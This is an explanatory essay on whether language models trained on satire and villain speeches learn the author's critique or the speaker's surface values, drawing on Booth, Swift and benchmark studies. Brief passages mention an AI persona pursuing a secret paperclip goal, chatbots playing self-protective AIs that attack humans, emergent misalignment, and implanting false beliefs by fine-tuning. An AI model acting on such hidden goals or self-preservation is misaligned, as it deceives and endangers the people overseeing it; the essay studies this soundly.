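# Whether language models absorb the critique or the surface values of ironic fiction

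## What it means to absorb a critique or a surface

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn most of what they know by predicting text that people have written. Much of that text is fiction, and a good deal of the fiction presents values that its author rejects. Satirists write in the voices of fools and bigots, and novelists and playwrights give long speeches to characters they would not want anyone to imitate. Human readers can usually still work out the author's attitude. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend, have begun to test whether a model trained on such writing ends up closer to the author's attitude or to the values the speaker states.

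The best-known English example is Swift's 1729 pamphlet *A Modest Proposal*, written in the voice of a public-spirited planner with a scheme to relieve poverty in Ireland. The planner estimates that poor parents have 120,000 children a year they cannot support. He would keep 20,000 of them for breeding and sell the rest, at a year old, as meat for the rich. He calculates that each child would cost two shillings to nurse and sell for ten, leaving the mother eight shillings' profit, and that the scheme would add £50,000 a year to the nation's wealth. He ends by assuring the reader that he has nothing to gain, since his youngest child is nine and his wife is past child-bearing.

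Swift recommends none of this, and he reveals his targets in the narrator's asides. The narrator admits that the meat will be expensive, and therefore suitable for landlords, who "have already devoured most of the parents". He says that infant flesh will not keep in salt for export, though he could name a country that would gladly eat up the whole Irish nation without salt. Late in the pamphlet he tells readers to stop bothering him with "other expedients", such as taxing absentees, buying Irish-made goods and teaching landlords some mercy towards their tenants. In the notes to his edition of Swift, Jack Lynch calls these serious proposals, several of which Swift put forward in his other publications.

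Swift's pamphlet carries two sets of values. Its *surface values* are those that the narrator states or acts on, such as that the poor are livestock and that a scheme is good if it is profitable. Its *authorial stance* is the attitude that the work as a whole takes toward those values, which here is fury. Reversing the surface values is not enough to recover this stance. A reader who concluded only that nobody should eat children would miss nearly everything Swift meant, and the narrator is right about a good deal, including the beggars in the streets and the rents that tenants cannot pay. In some lines, it is hard to tell whether Swift shares the narrator's view. For example, the narrator wants fewer Catholics in Ireland, and Swift, an Anglican clergyman, may have wanted that too.

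The surface also includes more than the pamphlet's literal proposal. It is hard to imagine a model recommending cannibalism because it was trained on the pamphlet. If the model absorbed anything from the surface, it would more likely be the planner's way of thinking, which prices human beings in shillings in a mildly benevolent tone.

### Narrator and implied author

Critics describe the distance between Swift and his planner in terms that the American literary scholar Wayne Booth introduced in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). Booth distinguished the narrator, who tells the story, from the *implied author*, the set of norms that a reader infers from the work. A narrator is reliable, in Booth's definition, when he "speaks for or acts in accordance with the norms of the work", and *unreliable* when he does not. Shen's entry "Unreliability" in the *Living Handbook of Narratology* describes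 the effect of unreliable narration as a secret communion between implied author and reader behind the narrator's back.

Shen describes how the critic James Phelan distinguishes narrators' failures about facts, about values, and about knowledge or perception. A narrator may report events accurately and misjudge them completely. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog", a boy helps his "honest" mother throw babies into a river that he supposes nature has provided for the purpose. The reader can believe him about the river and the babies, but not about his mother's honesty. Swift's planner fails in much the same way, and failures about values matter most for what a model might pick up.

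The implied author also differs from the living writer. Schmid, in *Implied Author* (2013), gives the case of Dostoevsky, whose late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely as a journalist. A model's behaviour should therefore be compared with the stance the work supports, even if the author expressed a different one elsewhere. That stance can be hard to identify. One of the standing objections to Booth that Schmid lists is that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify the implied author of any given text. Other critics think the stance depends largely on the reader, and Shen quotes Ansgar Nünning's remark that a pederast would find nothing wrong with Nabokov's *Lolita*. The same difficulty applies to language models, because before anyone can say that a model has missed the authorial stance, someone must establish what that stance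 is, which is far easier for Swift than for Nabokov.

*Irony* is the broader device, in which a writer says one thing and intends the reader to understand another. Booth returned to it in *A Rhetoric of Irony* (1974). The University of Waterloo's *Wayne C. Booth. A Rhetoric of Irony* summarises his account of "stable" irony, which the writer intends and hides, and whose meaning stays fixed once the reader has found it. The reader takes four steps, which in Swift's case run roughly as follows. First, the reader cannot accept the planner's statement that a well-nursed infant is a delicious and wholesome food. Second, the reader tries other explanations, for instance that the writer is mad. Third, the reader judges what this writer could actually know or believe. Finally, the reader settles on a meaning that fits that judgement, and understands the pamphlet as an attack on the people who would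 profit from the scheme. Booth thought that Swift meant all his readers to be deceived for a while and then to recognise the irony.

The judgement about the writer depends on knowledge from outside the text, such as who Swift was, what English policy had done to Irish trade, and how pamphlets by economic projectors usually sounded. Booth also allowed for unstable irony, in which the writer undermines the surface meaning without offering a definite one to replace it. Such works may have no critique to absorb.

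*Satire* uses ridicule to attack a vice or an injustice. *Satire, honey and tears* (Skalicky, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a process in which authors and audiences openly admonish a moral failure or social problem, and defines satirical news as critique that looks and feels like legitimate news. Irony and satire overlap, but a lot of satire is direct abuse, and irony often has no target.

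A *villain monologue* is a speech in which a character whom the work condemns explains or defends what he is doing. As Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Booth's unreliable narrators are mostly mistaken, not lying; they think better of themselves than the author does. A villain, by contrast, can be entirely lucid. Iago tells the audience of *Othello* that he hates the Moor and intends to ruin him, and both statements are true. Shakespeare condemns him through the rest of the play, by showing what his plan does to Othello and Desdemona. This matters for training data because a web page of famous quotations can include the speech but leave out most of the condemnation. A text's *frame* is whatever in or around it shows a reader how to take it, such as an ironic cue, a label or the surrounding plot. Swift built much of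 his frame into the planner's own sentences, while a villain's frame is often several scenes away.

### How developers build a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages through the model. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. A model that has only been through pretraining is a *base model*. It generates a likely continuation of whatever text it is given, such as the first page of Swift's pamphlet.

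In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a short story that a base model completed. In the story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. They argue that to continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the story's "implicit author", a figure close to Booth's implied author. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*. A persona can be based on a real person, an invented one, or an AI in a film.

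*Post-training* is the later stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers write or collect dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust the model's parameters to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues think this refines one of the many personas that pretraining made available, and that a chatbot's user is mainly dealing with that persona. They are unsure how complete this picture is. Even so, it helps to separate the network from the persona it is producing, because a base model has no single set of values that satire could corrupt or improve. It can continue the planner's pamphlet in the planner's voice and Swift's letters in Swift's. Worries about surface values are mostly about whether the assistant picks up something of the planner, or of Iago, that shows in its answers when no one has asked for fiction.

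### Three questions in one

The question of whether a model "absorbs" satire combines three questions: whether it can recognise the stance of a text it is shown, what training on such a text changes inside it, and how it then behaves in conversations unrelated to the text. Researchers use different methods for each, and the answers need not agree.

Recognition is the ability to read a text in the prompt and say what its writer meant, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Automatic tests, such as the narrator classification of Brei and colleagues or the satire explanations in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), measure only this ability.

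Pretraining on the pamphlet makes each next word slightly more probable, and those words are the planner's. This might strengthen something like the planner's outlook, or it might instead strengthen what the model represents about Swift or about satire as a genre, or only its ability to predict eighteenth-century prose. A perfect score on a comprehension test would not distinguish these possibilities, because it measures what the finished model can work out when prompted, not how a particular text changed it. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, or train otherwise identical models on different texts and compare them.

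Knowing that a model has changed internally is also not enough to predict how it will act. Training on many fictional villains could make a model better at writing villains on request without changing how the assistant behaves. It could also shift the assistant's advice on an unrelated subject, which an ordinary test of literary understanding would not detect.

### How people fare with satire

Human readers are the natural comparison for language models, and they are far from perfect at recognising irony. For *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 American undergraduates a three-minute clip from *The Colbert Report*, a television comedy in which Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative pundit and rarely broke character. In the clip, Colbert interviews the left-wing radio host Amy Goodman and tells her that conservatives are right and liberals wrong.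 More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and believed what he said about liberals. Each step towards "very conservative" on a seven-point scale added 0.377 to a three-item index of perceived sincerity, after controls for sex, race, age, income, party and previous viewing. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny.

Some newspapers concluded from this that conservatives had missed the joke. In an interview with WNYC Studios, LaMarre corrected them: conservative viewers knew that the show was satire and that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed his real target was liberal thinking. They noticed the irony but misread the stance behind it. Booth had warned that readers find irony hardest to detect when it mocks their own beliefs. All the students in the study came from one university and saw the same clip, so the study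 compares kinds of viewers and cannot show that the clip changed anyone's opinions.

LaMarre and colleagues also raised the possibility, without testing it, that viewers who understand that Colbert is joking might, weeks later, remember the statement but forget who said it or that it was a joke. This is the closest human parallel to the worry about training, because what viewers understood at the time would differ from what they remembered later.

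*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) comes nearer to measuring what people retain from satire. It analyses responses from 480 Democrats and Republicans in a panel of Americans that the polling firm YouGov surveyed every two weeks for six months in 2019. Over the course of the surveys, participants judged 120 false political claims that had spread widely online, 48 of which came from satirical articles. One satirical claim was that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had pretended not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. On average, 7 percent of participants called a satire-based claim "definitely true", with a range from under 3 to about 16 percent. The average was 9 percent for falsehoods from other sources.

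The 7 percent should be discounted somewhat. In a similar survey, an average of 4 percent of people rated falsehoods the researchers had invented as "definitely true", which suggests that some people choose that answer to support their party. Poulsen and colleagues also never showed anyone the satire. Participants saw a plain sentence without the joke or the name of the site, and many may have met the claim only second-hand, from someone who repeated it as news. The study therefore tells us less about how well people recognise satire than about what happens when a satirical claim circulates without the joke or its source. The result is fairly reassuring, since most people did not believe the claims, though for a few claims, more than one in ten did. But these were claims about facts, and neither study set out to test whether satire affects values, such as whether a reader who laughs at Swift's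 planner becomes a little more willing to put a price on the poor.

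## What learning to predict text should teach

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next words, whether or not their author was serious. What a model learns from satire should therefore depend on what helps it predict satire, and there are two plausible accounts of what helps. The *stance hypothesis* is that a model predicts well by working out who is writing and why, so training on Swift's pamphlet would teach it about a furious satirist and his critique. The *surface hypothesis* is that a model learns mostly which words and deeds go together, so the same training would teach it to connect the poor with livestock and prices.

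### Inferring who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms an approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation influences what the model writes. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which some writers believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions by a single writer, and trained a small neural network to predict them without labels identifying the writers.

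Articles by the consistent authors don't contradict themselves, although the encyclopedia as a whole does, so the network could predict better by inferring the author's type early. It learned to do this, and a simple classifier that read its internal activity partway through an article identified the type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for one consistent type, it produced that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. He also cites an experiment on real text, in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy.

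The encyclopedists and the product reviewers both write what they believe. But when a satirist states something, that is evidence that he doesn't believe it, and a model would have to learn this reversal separately. The experiments make it plausible that a model can infer the hidden author of a text, but they do not test irony.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role, drawing on characters from the novels, screenplays and biographies in its training text. In their account, the model starts with many possible characters, and the range narrows as the text goes on to those who could have said everything so far. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object. If the player asked for the answer twice, the answerer could name two different objects, each consistent with every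 earlier reply. Similarly, after a few sentences from Swift's planner, both a satirist and a crank are still possible authors.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this account to post-training. They credit the underlying idea to Andreas, Shanahan and the pseudonymous writer janus, among others. Formally, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each exchange in post-training is then evidence about those hypotheses. If *h* is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, *x* a prompt and *y* the reply in the training data, the new weight of *h* is proportional to P(*h*) × P(*y* | *x*, *h*), so hypotheses that made the reply likely gain weight relative to the others. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also claim that the United States has 38 states, because a person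 who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues think it too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, but they find the view useful for predicting behaviour.

If that is right, satire and villainy in the pretraining text give the model more characters to imitate. How much this affects the assistant depends on which characters later training makes it resemble.

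### Learning which words go together

The surface hypothesis comes from the suspicion that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce patterns of words without modelling anything behind them. A weaker version would also be a problem. Even if a model represents authors quite well, training on a text might still strengthen the text's surface associations, almost regardless of who wrote it or why.

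Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models preferred wrong answers, large models more than small ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38 to 58 percent. The models had evidently learned something about how answers differ between speakers, but without a hint about the speaker they tended to repeat common answers.

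Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the source of a claim affects how well a model learns it in *Believe It or Not*. They taught Meta's Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, using *synthetic document fine-tuning*, further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. They then rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model adopted the false claims to the same degree each time. Stating a claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more.

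This result is discouraging for satire, because Swift's planner states his values directly and consistently, while Swift conveys his own in asides. But Slocum and colleagues used no ironic documents, and removing an expert's name is a far weaker signal than showing that the writer is joking. They also implanted facts, which may not behave like values.

### One cue, and what it is worth

A small calculation shows how a model could infer satire, and when training would reward it for doing so. Suppose that a model is partway through an unsigned pamphlet that recommends some cruelty to the poor. Of the similar pamphlets in its training text, one in ten was satire and the rest were sincere, so it starts with a probability of 0.1 for satire and 0.9 for sincerity. It then reaches a cue, such as the planner's remark that landlords have already devoured the parents. Say that a satirist would write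 such a line with probability 0.3 and a sincere author with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of satire:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.039 ≈ 0.77

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly good cues raise the probability. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to about 0.99.

The narrator's next sentence will probably be another cruel one, whether the author is a satirist or sincere. If both kinds of author would write a cruel sentence next with probability 0.5, the model should predict one with probability 0.5, whether it puts the chance of satire at 10 percent or 77 percent. Recognizing the satire doesn't improve this prediction. Training can teach the model to distinguish satire from sincerity only where the two lead to different continuations.

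Suppose instead that the pamphlet ends with a note in which the author disowns the narrator, and that such a note has a probability of 0.2 if the pamphlet is satire and 0.001 if it is sincere. A model that did not use the cue would give the note a probability of about 0.02, and a model that did would give it about 0.15, so training would push the first model towards the second. A hostile review, an editor's introduction or an angry comment thread can have the same effect if it appears alongside the satire. The satire itself can too, since Swift's planner keeps making remarks that no sincere planner would make. The problem is worst for deadpan satire that nobody discusses.

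A model also has to keep track of the stance through long stretches where it doesn't affect the next word. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do something similar. They trained one on sequences in which two random bits precede a third that depends on both. An ideal predictor passes through 36 distinct states of knowledge, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol but imply different futures. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal ones (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). By analogy, a language model could retain the information that a pamphlet is satirical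 through pages where it doesn't help prediction, if the model had learned that such information often matters later.

Even if a model infers a stance while reading the pamphlet, training on it may teach the model something else. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to this question in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained a model on definitions of the aliases and questions about the people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for true definitions and the other only for false ones. In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions with each string, all of them accurate, but no questions about the new aliases. Afterwards, it answered questions better about the new aliases whose definitions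 carried the string previously used for true ones, even though it had predicted both sets of definitions equally well during training.

A model can learn from some documents which sources to rely on, and then absorb later documents differently, even though it isn't rewarded for doing so at the time. If the same holds for irony, labelled satire and reviews could teach a model how to take unlabelled satire. But the evidence for this is thin. The effect was small and the data artificial, and in one test a new string did better than the trustworthy one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. In the first round, the model also partly absorbed the false definitions, even though this made its answers slightly worse. The researchers suspect simple "association by proximity", and a model that picked up the surface values of satire would be learning in the same way.

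### How cues get lost

A cue can help a model interpret a passage only if both fall in the same training sequence. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length sequences, and the model predicts each word only from earlier words in the same sequence. Iago explains his plan in the first act of *Othello* and Desdemona dies in the last, so a cut may well fall between them. Nabokov opens *Lolita* with a foreword in which a fictitious editor calls the narrator horrible, but a sequence from the middle of the novel leaves it out. In 2022, Andreas listed short context windows, then a few thousand words or word-pieces, as one reason models fail to infer a text's author. Longer windows have since eased this problem for long books.

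They don't help when the cue never entered the data. Programs that collect web pages typically keep the main text of an article and discard menus, banners and sidebars. On a satirical news site, the discarded masthead may be the only explicit sign that the article is a joke. People who repost the article or quote a paragraph also remove that sign. In the worked example, a model that never sees the cue keeps the probability of satire at 0.1, so it treats the pamphlet as nine times more likely to be sincere than satirical. It would then learn the surface values even if the stance hypothesis were correct about how models learn.

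*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the side effects of training a model on documents that confidently describe things that do not exist. The experiment gives an idea of what happens when a model learns from invented material that isn't marked as fiction.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measures the gap between the probability a model gives to real things being real and the probability it gives to fictional things being real. For invented things, the gap fell from 0.938 to 0.620 because the model now gave them about a one-in-three chance of being real, while it remained confident about real things. For well-known fiction, the gap stayed almost as large as before.

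A model is probably also less likely to take satire literally if the satire is famous. A model that has seen many essays about Swift may recognise his pamphlet from a single sentence, but it has no such help with an obscure parody on a blog. Andreas suggests that developers could supply some of the missing information by annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals.

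### What each hypothesis predicts

For satire, the two hypotheses differ most clearly when someone changes the framing but not the words, for example by adding an author's note to Swift's pamphlet. On the stance hypothesis, the note should change what a model learns. An assistant trained on the annotated version might object a little more readily when a user puts a price on human lives, or might not change at all. On the surface hypothesis, the note should matter little, and either version would nudge the assistant towards the planner's way of counting people as costs, perhaps in an answer about housing policy.

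A villain's speech usually comes with a clear authorial stance, if the rest of the story is there. The stance hypothesis predicts that a model will learn that plays condemn men like Iago, while the surface hypothesis predicts that fluent excuses for betrayal will become slightly more likely in every context. The persona selection model adds a complication, because a model can learn that a character is condemned and still have the assistant play that character. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a familiar figure in science fiction, and that a suitably prompted chatbot will play it. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. A model could understand that these stories are warnings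 and still use them to predict how an AI with a secret would behave, and training on descriptions of AI conduct does appear to shift how assistants act.

Unreliable narrators should be difficult on either hypothesis. A model that had learned the stance of Bierce's "Oil of Dog" would reject the boy's opinion of his mother, while one that had learned the surface values would adopt it. But many unreliable narrators give only weak cues that they are unreliable. If a cue is three times as likely under irony as under sincerity, rather than thirty times, the probability of irony in the worked example rises only from 0.1 to 0.25, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would take the narrator at his word.

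### Where each hypothesis is weakest

Even if the stance hypothesis is true, it may explain little about the assistant's values. A model must distinguish satirists from bigots to predict satire well, but it doesn't need to agree with the satirists. Researchers have found internal features for sarcasm, but a model could use these to write either satire or sincere bigotry on request. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character's answers changes a model's answers far more than what it represents as true. The author a model infers may also be a bad influence. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model simulates a story around the assistant, in which a helpful character slowly becomes corrupt because the plot calls for it.

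The persona selection model also risks being flexible enough to explain opposite results. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the post by Marks and colleagues, using the example of *emergent misalignment*, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain it by saying that someone who slips flaws into code is probably malicious. The reader objected that if the training had done no wider harm, they could have explained that just as easily, since most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The reply was that the examples looked deliberate, and that the opposite of the bird names result would have been hard to explain. The reader partly conceded the second point, but still wanted predictions made in advance. Fiction needs such predictions too, because the theory could explain either an assistant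 that imitates Iago or one that ignores him.

The surface hypothesis does not easily explain cases in which similar words teach a model different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned more from an accurate definition when it followed one meaningless string than when it followed another, and Andreas's network tracked authors whom no word in the text identified. A defender of the surface hypothesis can answer that strings and mastheads are words too, and that a model simply learns which other words go with them. But if those associations change how a model interprets everything that follows, they have the same effect as inferring an author, and the two hypotheses no longer differ. The surface hypothesis is a distinct claim only if it means that frames make little difference to what a model learns, and experiments that vary the frame can disprove that.

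## How well models recognise irony and authorial stance

If training on satire teaches a model about satirists, the model should recognise satire. Repeated failure would be strong evidence against the stance hypothesis, but success would be much weaker evidence for it, because a reading test cannot show where the ability came from. Most published research tests this ability, and the best results have improved greatly since 2021.

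### A critique that GPT-3 lost

In 2021, OpenAI gave a few academics early access to GPT-3, which was then a base model. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differ from those common in the United States. One of these texts was a two-sentence passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949) about the average Western man's ideal woman, who submits to him freely but resists enough to make his victory flattering. De Beauvoir describes this fantasy ironically, as part of a critique of male pride.

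The researchers ran the de Beauvoir passage nine times, in English or French, and only three outputs kept her critique. One of the others turned it into dating advice, saying that women find nice men boring and dangerous men attractive. Another copied the French and added that the text was a call to rape. The dating advice accepts a version of the values de Beauvoir was mocking. The accusation rejects those values but attributes them to her, so it also misses her stance.

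Johnson and colleagues think American values in GPT-3's training text overrode de Beauvoir's, but nine summaries of one passage are little evidence for that. The passage contains no open sign of disapproval, and a base model continues a request for a summary as it would any other text.

### Explaining satirical news

Five years later, the best models do far better on a related task. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Kanay Gupta, David Liu and Aditya Joshi collected 500 articles from the *Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site, and 500 from its American counterpart, *The Onion*. They had four small open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters each explain the articles, and two much stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, explain 100 of the Australian ones.

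Each model could search the web before answering. It then had to name the satire's target, meaning the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article, and explain the joke. One version of the prompt used Booth's terms. It asked what the narrator presents on the surface, what the implied author believes, and how the gap between them produces the satire. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked every answer from 1 to 5. With the literary prompt, the average marks for the Australian articles were:

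| Model | Satire target | Surface account | Implied author | How the gap works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 3.37 | 2.54 | 2.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 3.94 | 3.55 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 |

The small models described the surface of an article fairly well, but they were mostly worse at saying what its author believed and worse again at explaining how the two combined. They did worst at identifying the target of the satire. About half of their answers there scored 1, often because the model repeated the article's inventions as facts. One *Onion* article described a man's disappointment at finishing a carton of ice cream "right when he was hitting his stride". The model named the fictional man as the target and missed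 the joke, which applies the language of sport to overeating.

In another case, the *Betoota Advocate* mocked a woman who looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. The model gave this invented person 38,000 Instagram followers and a career in recruitment. It also correctly explained that the author expects her to keep scrolling, and scored 5 out of 5 for this. A model can therefore identify the author's stance correctly and still treat the story as a report of real events.

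The GPT-5.6 models scored more than twice as high as the small models on identifying the target. Some of that advantage probably comes from knowing the news rather than from skill with irony, since naming the target of an Australian joke often requires knowing what had just happened in Australia. Gupta and colleagues also found that all four small models identified the type of narrator more accurately in *The Onion* than in the *Betoota Advocate*, and suggest that the models may be more familiar with American satire. But all four scored slightly lower on the implied author for *The Onion*, so familiarity does not seem to have helped them recognise the stance.

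Booth's vocabulary was unnecessary. The literary prompt improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons with a plain request. Gupta and colleagues then tried a control prompt that asked for the same four steps in ordinary language, including what "the writer actually believes". It beat the plain request in all eight comparisons and the literary prompt in seven of them. The instruction to separate the surface meaning from the writer's belief helped the models. Longer answers may also have raised their scores, since a machine judge can rate an answer higher for its length.

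The small models seem to have partly defaulted to one label instead of judging each narrator. The literary prompt offered four types of narrator. Llama and Qwen2.5 called most of the narrators naive, while Mistral called most of the same narrators mad.

The marks call for some caution. The judge had no reference answers, so it could not fully check claims about recent local events. To test it, the three researchers marked 50 of Llama's answers to Australian articles themselves. The judge was stricter than they were, but its marks correlated with theirs at 0.68 for the target and 0.62 for the implied author. The researchers agreed well with one another about targets, only moderately about implied authors, and not at all about how well an answer described the surface.

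They did not check the near-perfect marks for GPT-5.6 in this way. Machine judges can also be too generous. *Poller* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of poetry understanding gave higher marks than people did. The gap between GPT-5.6 and the small models is too large to attribute to the judge, but a literary critic might not give GPT-5.6 full marks.

### Unreliable narrators

Satirical news usually has an absurd headline and a familiar format, whereas a novel may give the reader much less help. Brei and colleagues built a dataset called TUNA to test whether models can identify unreliable narrators in less obvious cases. It contains 817 short first-person texts, of which 499 are excerpts from fiction and the rest are blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with degrees in English literature labelled them for three kinds of unreliability:

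- *Intra-narrational* unreliability shows in the narrator's own phrasing, for example in hedges, digressions or an admission of poor memory.
- *Inter-narrational* unreliability comes from a second point of view. Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes an unreliable younger self and gives no sign of having changed.
- *Inter-textual* unreliability means that the narrator fits a stock type: the naif, the madman, the rogue or the clown, who presents every failure in a flattering light.

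The first two tests would miss Swift's planner, because he speaks with complete confidence and nobody in the pamphlet contradicts him. Only the stock types come close to capturing the gap between narrator and implied author, and Bierce's boy by the river would clearly count as a naif. The dataset excludes villains like Iago because Brei and colleagues followed Booth in leaving out narrators who mean to deceive.

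Annotators working separately agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.75 for intra-narrational, 0.71 for inter-narrational and 0.73 for inter-textual unreliability. The models did much worse. The table gives their scores with instructions alone, followed in brackets by their best scores under any method, including worked examples and, for the open models, further training. Scores are macro-F1, an average across the possible labels that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

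| Model | Intra-narrational | Inter-narrational | Inter-textual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 (57) | 24 (34) | 18 (21) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 (64) | 29 (34) | 29 (31) |
| Mistral 7B | 57 (57) | 19 (33) | 20 (30) |
| Phi-3 medium | 60 (60) | 25 (36) | 28 (28) |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 (52) | 28 (31) | 18 (21) |
| o3-mini | 42 (44) | 32 (32) | 17 (17) |

Brei and colleagues conclude that stock types are the hardest because they require the most abstract inference. That may be true, but the three tasks also have different numbers of labels. Random guessing would score at most about 50 with two labels, 33 with three and 20 with five, so some decline from left to right is inevitable. Several models did little better than guessing on any of the tasks. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, had the lowest scores for phrasing and for stock types.

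All six models are now old, and the satire results suggest that current ones would do better. The short excerpts may also have made the task harder than reading a book. The fiction samples average under 200 tokens (word-pieces), and a narrator who seems trustworthy on one page may prove unreliable fifty pages later. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) argues for longer tests for this reason. It also proposes questions such as "Why is this passage ironic?", which would require a model to explain its answer instead of just picking a label.

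### Ambiguity, contradiction and sarcasm

In *The LALA Benchmark*, a broader test from October 2026, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues put 236 open-ended questions, written by experts in linguistics and literature, to 17 language models. Human experts and two machine judges compared the answers with ideal ones. The models did best on the logical relations between statements, but even the strongest struggled with ambiguity, literary style and questions that contained misleading assumptions. Deadpan irony depends on these things, so models that earned near-perfect marks for explaining the *Betoota Advocate* would probably do less well with Nabokov.

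Models can also miss plain contradictions. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested models on pairs of stories, one coherent and one in which a character behaves inconsistently. Neither ordinary assistants nor reasoning models could reliably tell them apart, whether they rated the stories on a scale or answered true-or-false questions. Yet the models' internal activity seemed to distinguish the two. In Booth's account, a reader of irony begins by noticing that something in the surface meaning cannot be right, and these models may have detected the inconsistency without reporting it.

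Models can also see a pun where there is none. *Pun Unintended* (2025) replaced the word that carries a pun's double meaning with a random one, such as "ukulele" for "attention", and the models often still took the sentence for a pun. They seem to have relied partly on the familiar form of a joke. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem in older research on satire, where programs trained to separate satire from fake news learned to rely on stylistic cues and ignored the content of the joke.

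Sarcasm has the longest record of testing, though much of it concerns older models. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises SarcasmBench, a 2024 comparison of eleven large language models with eight smaller ones. GPT-4 was clearly the best of the large models, but the smaller ones, which had been trained on labelled examples of sarcasm, still beat it. *The Register Gap* (2026) notes that asking a model to reason step by step could make its results worse. It also notes that a Nigerian speaker can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, a cue that the usual English tests miss. A model trained on few examples of that convention would take the words literally.

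### Writing irony and satire

A model that can write irony does not necessarily recognise it. In *Me, Myself and Irony* (2025), Veale asked GPT-4o mini to invent 1,000 ironic comparisons, one of which called the fighter Conor McGregor the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship. In separate conversations, he asked the same model what each speaker most likely felt towards the subject. The answer was admiration for 69 percent of the comparisons, including the one about McGregor.

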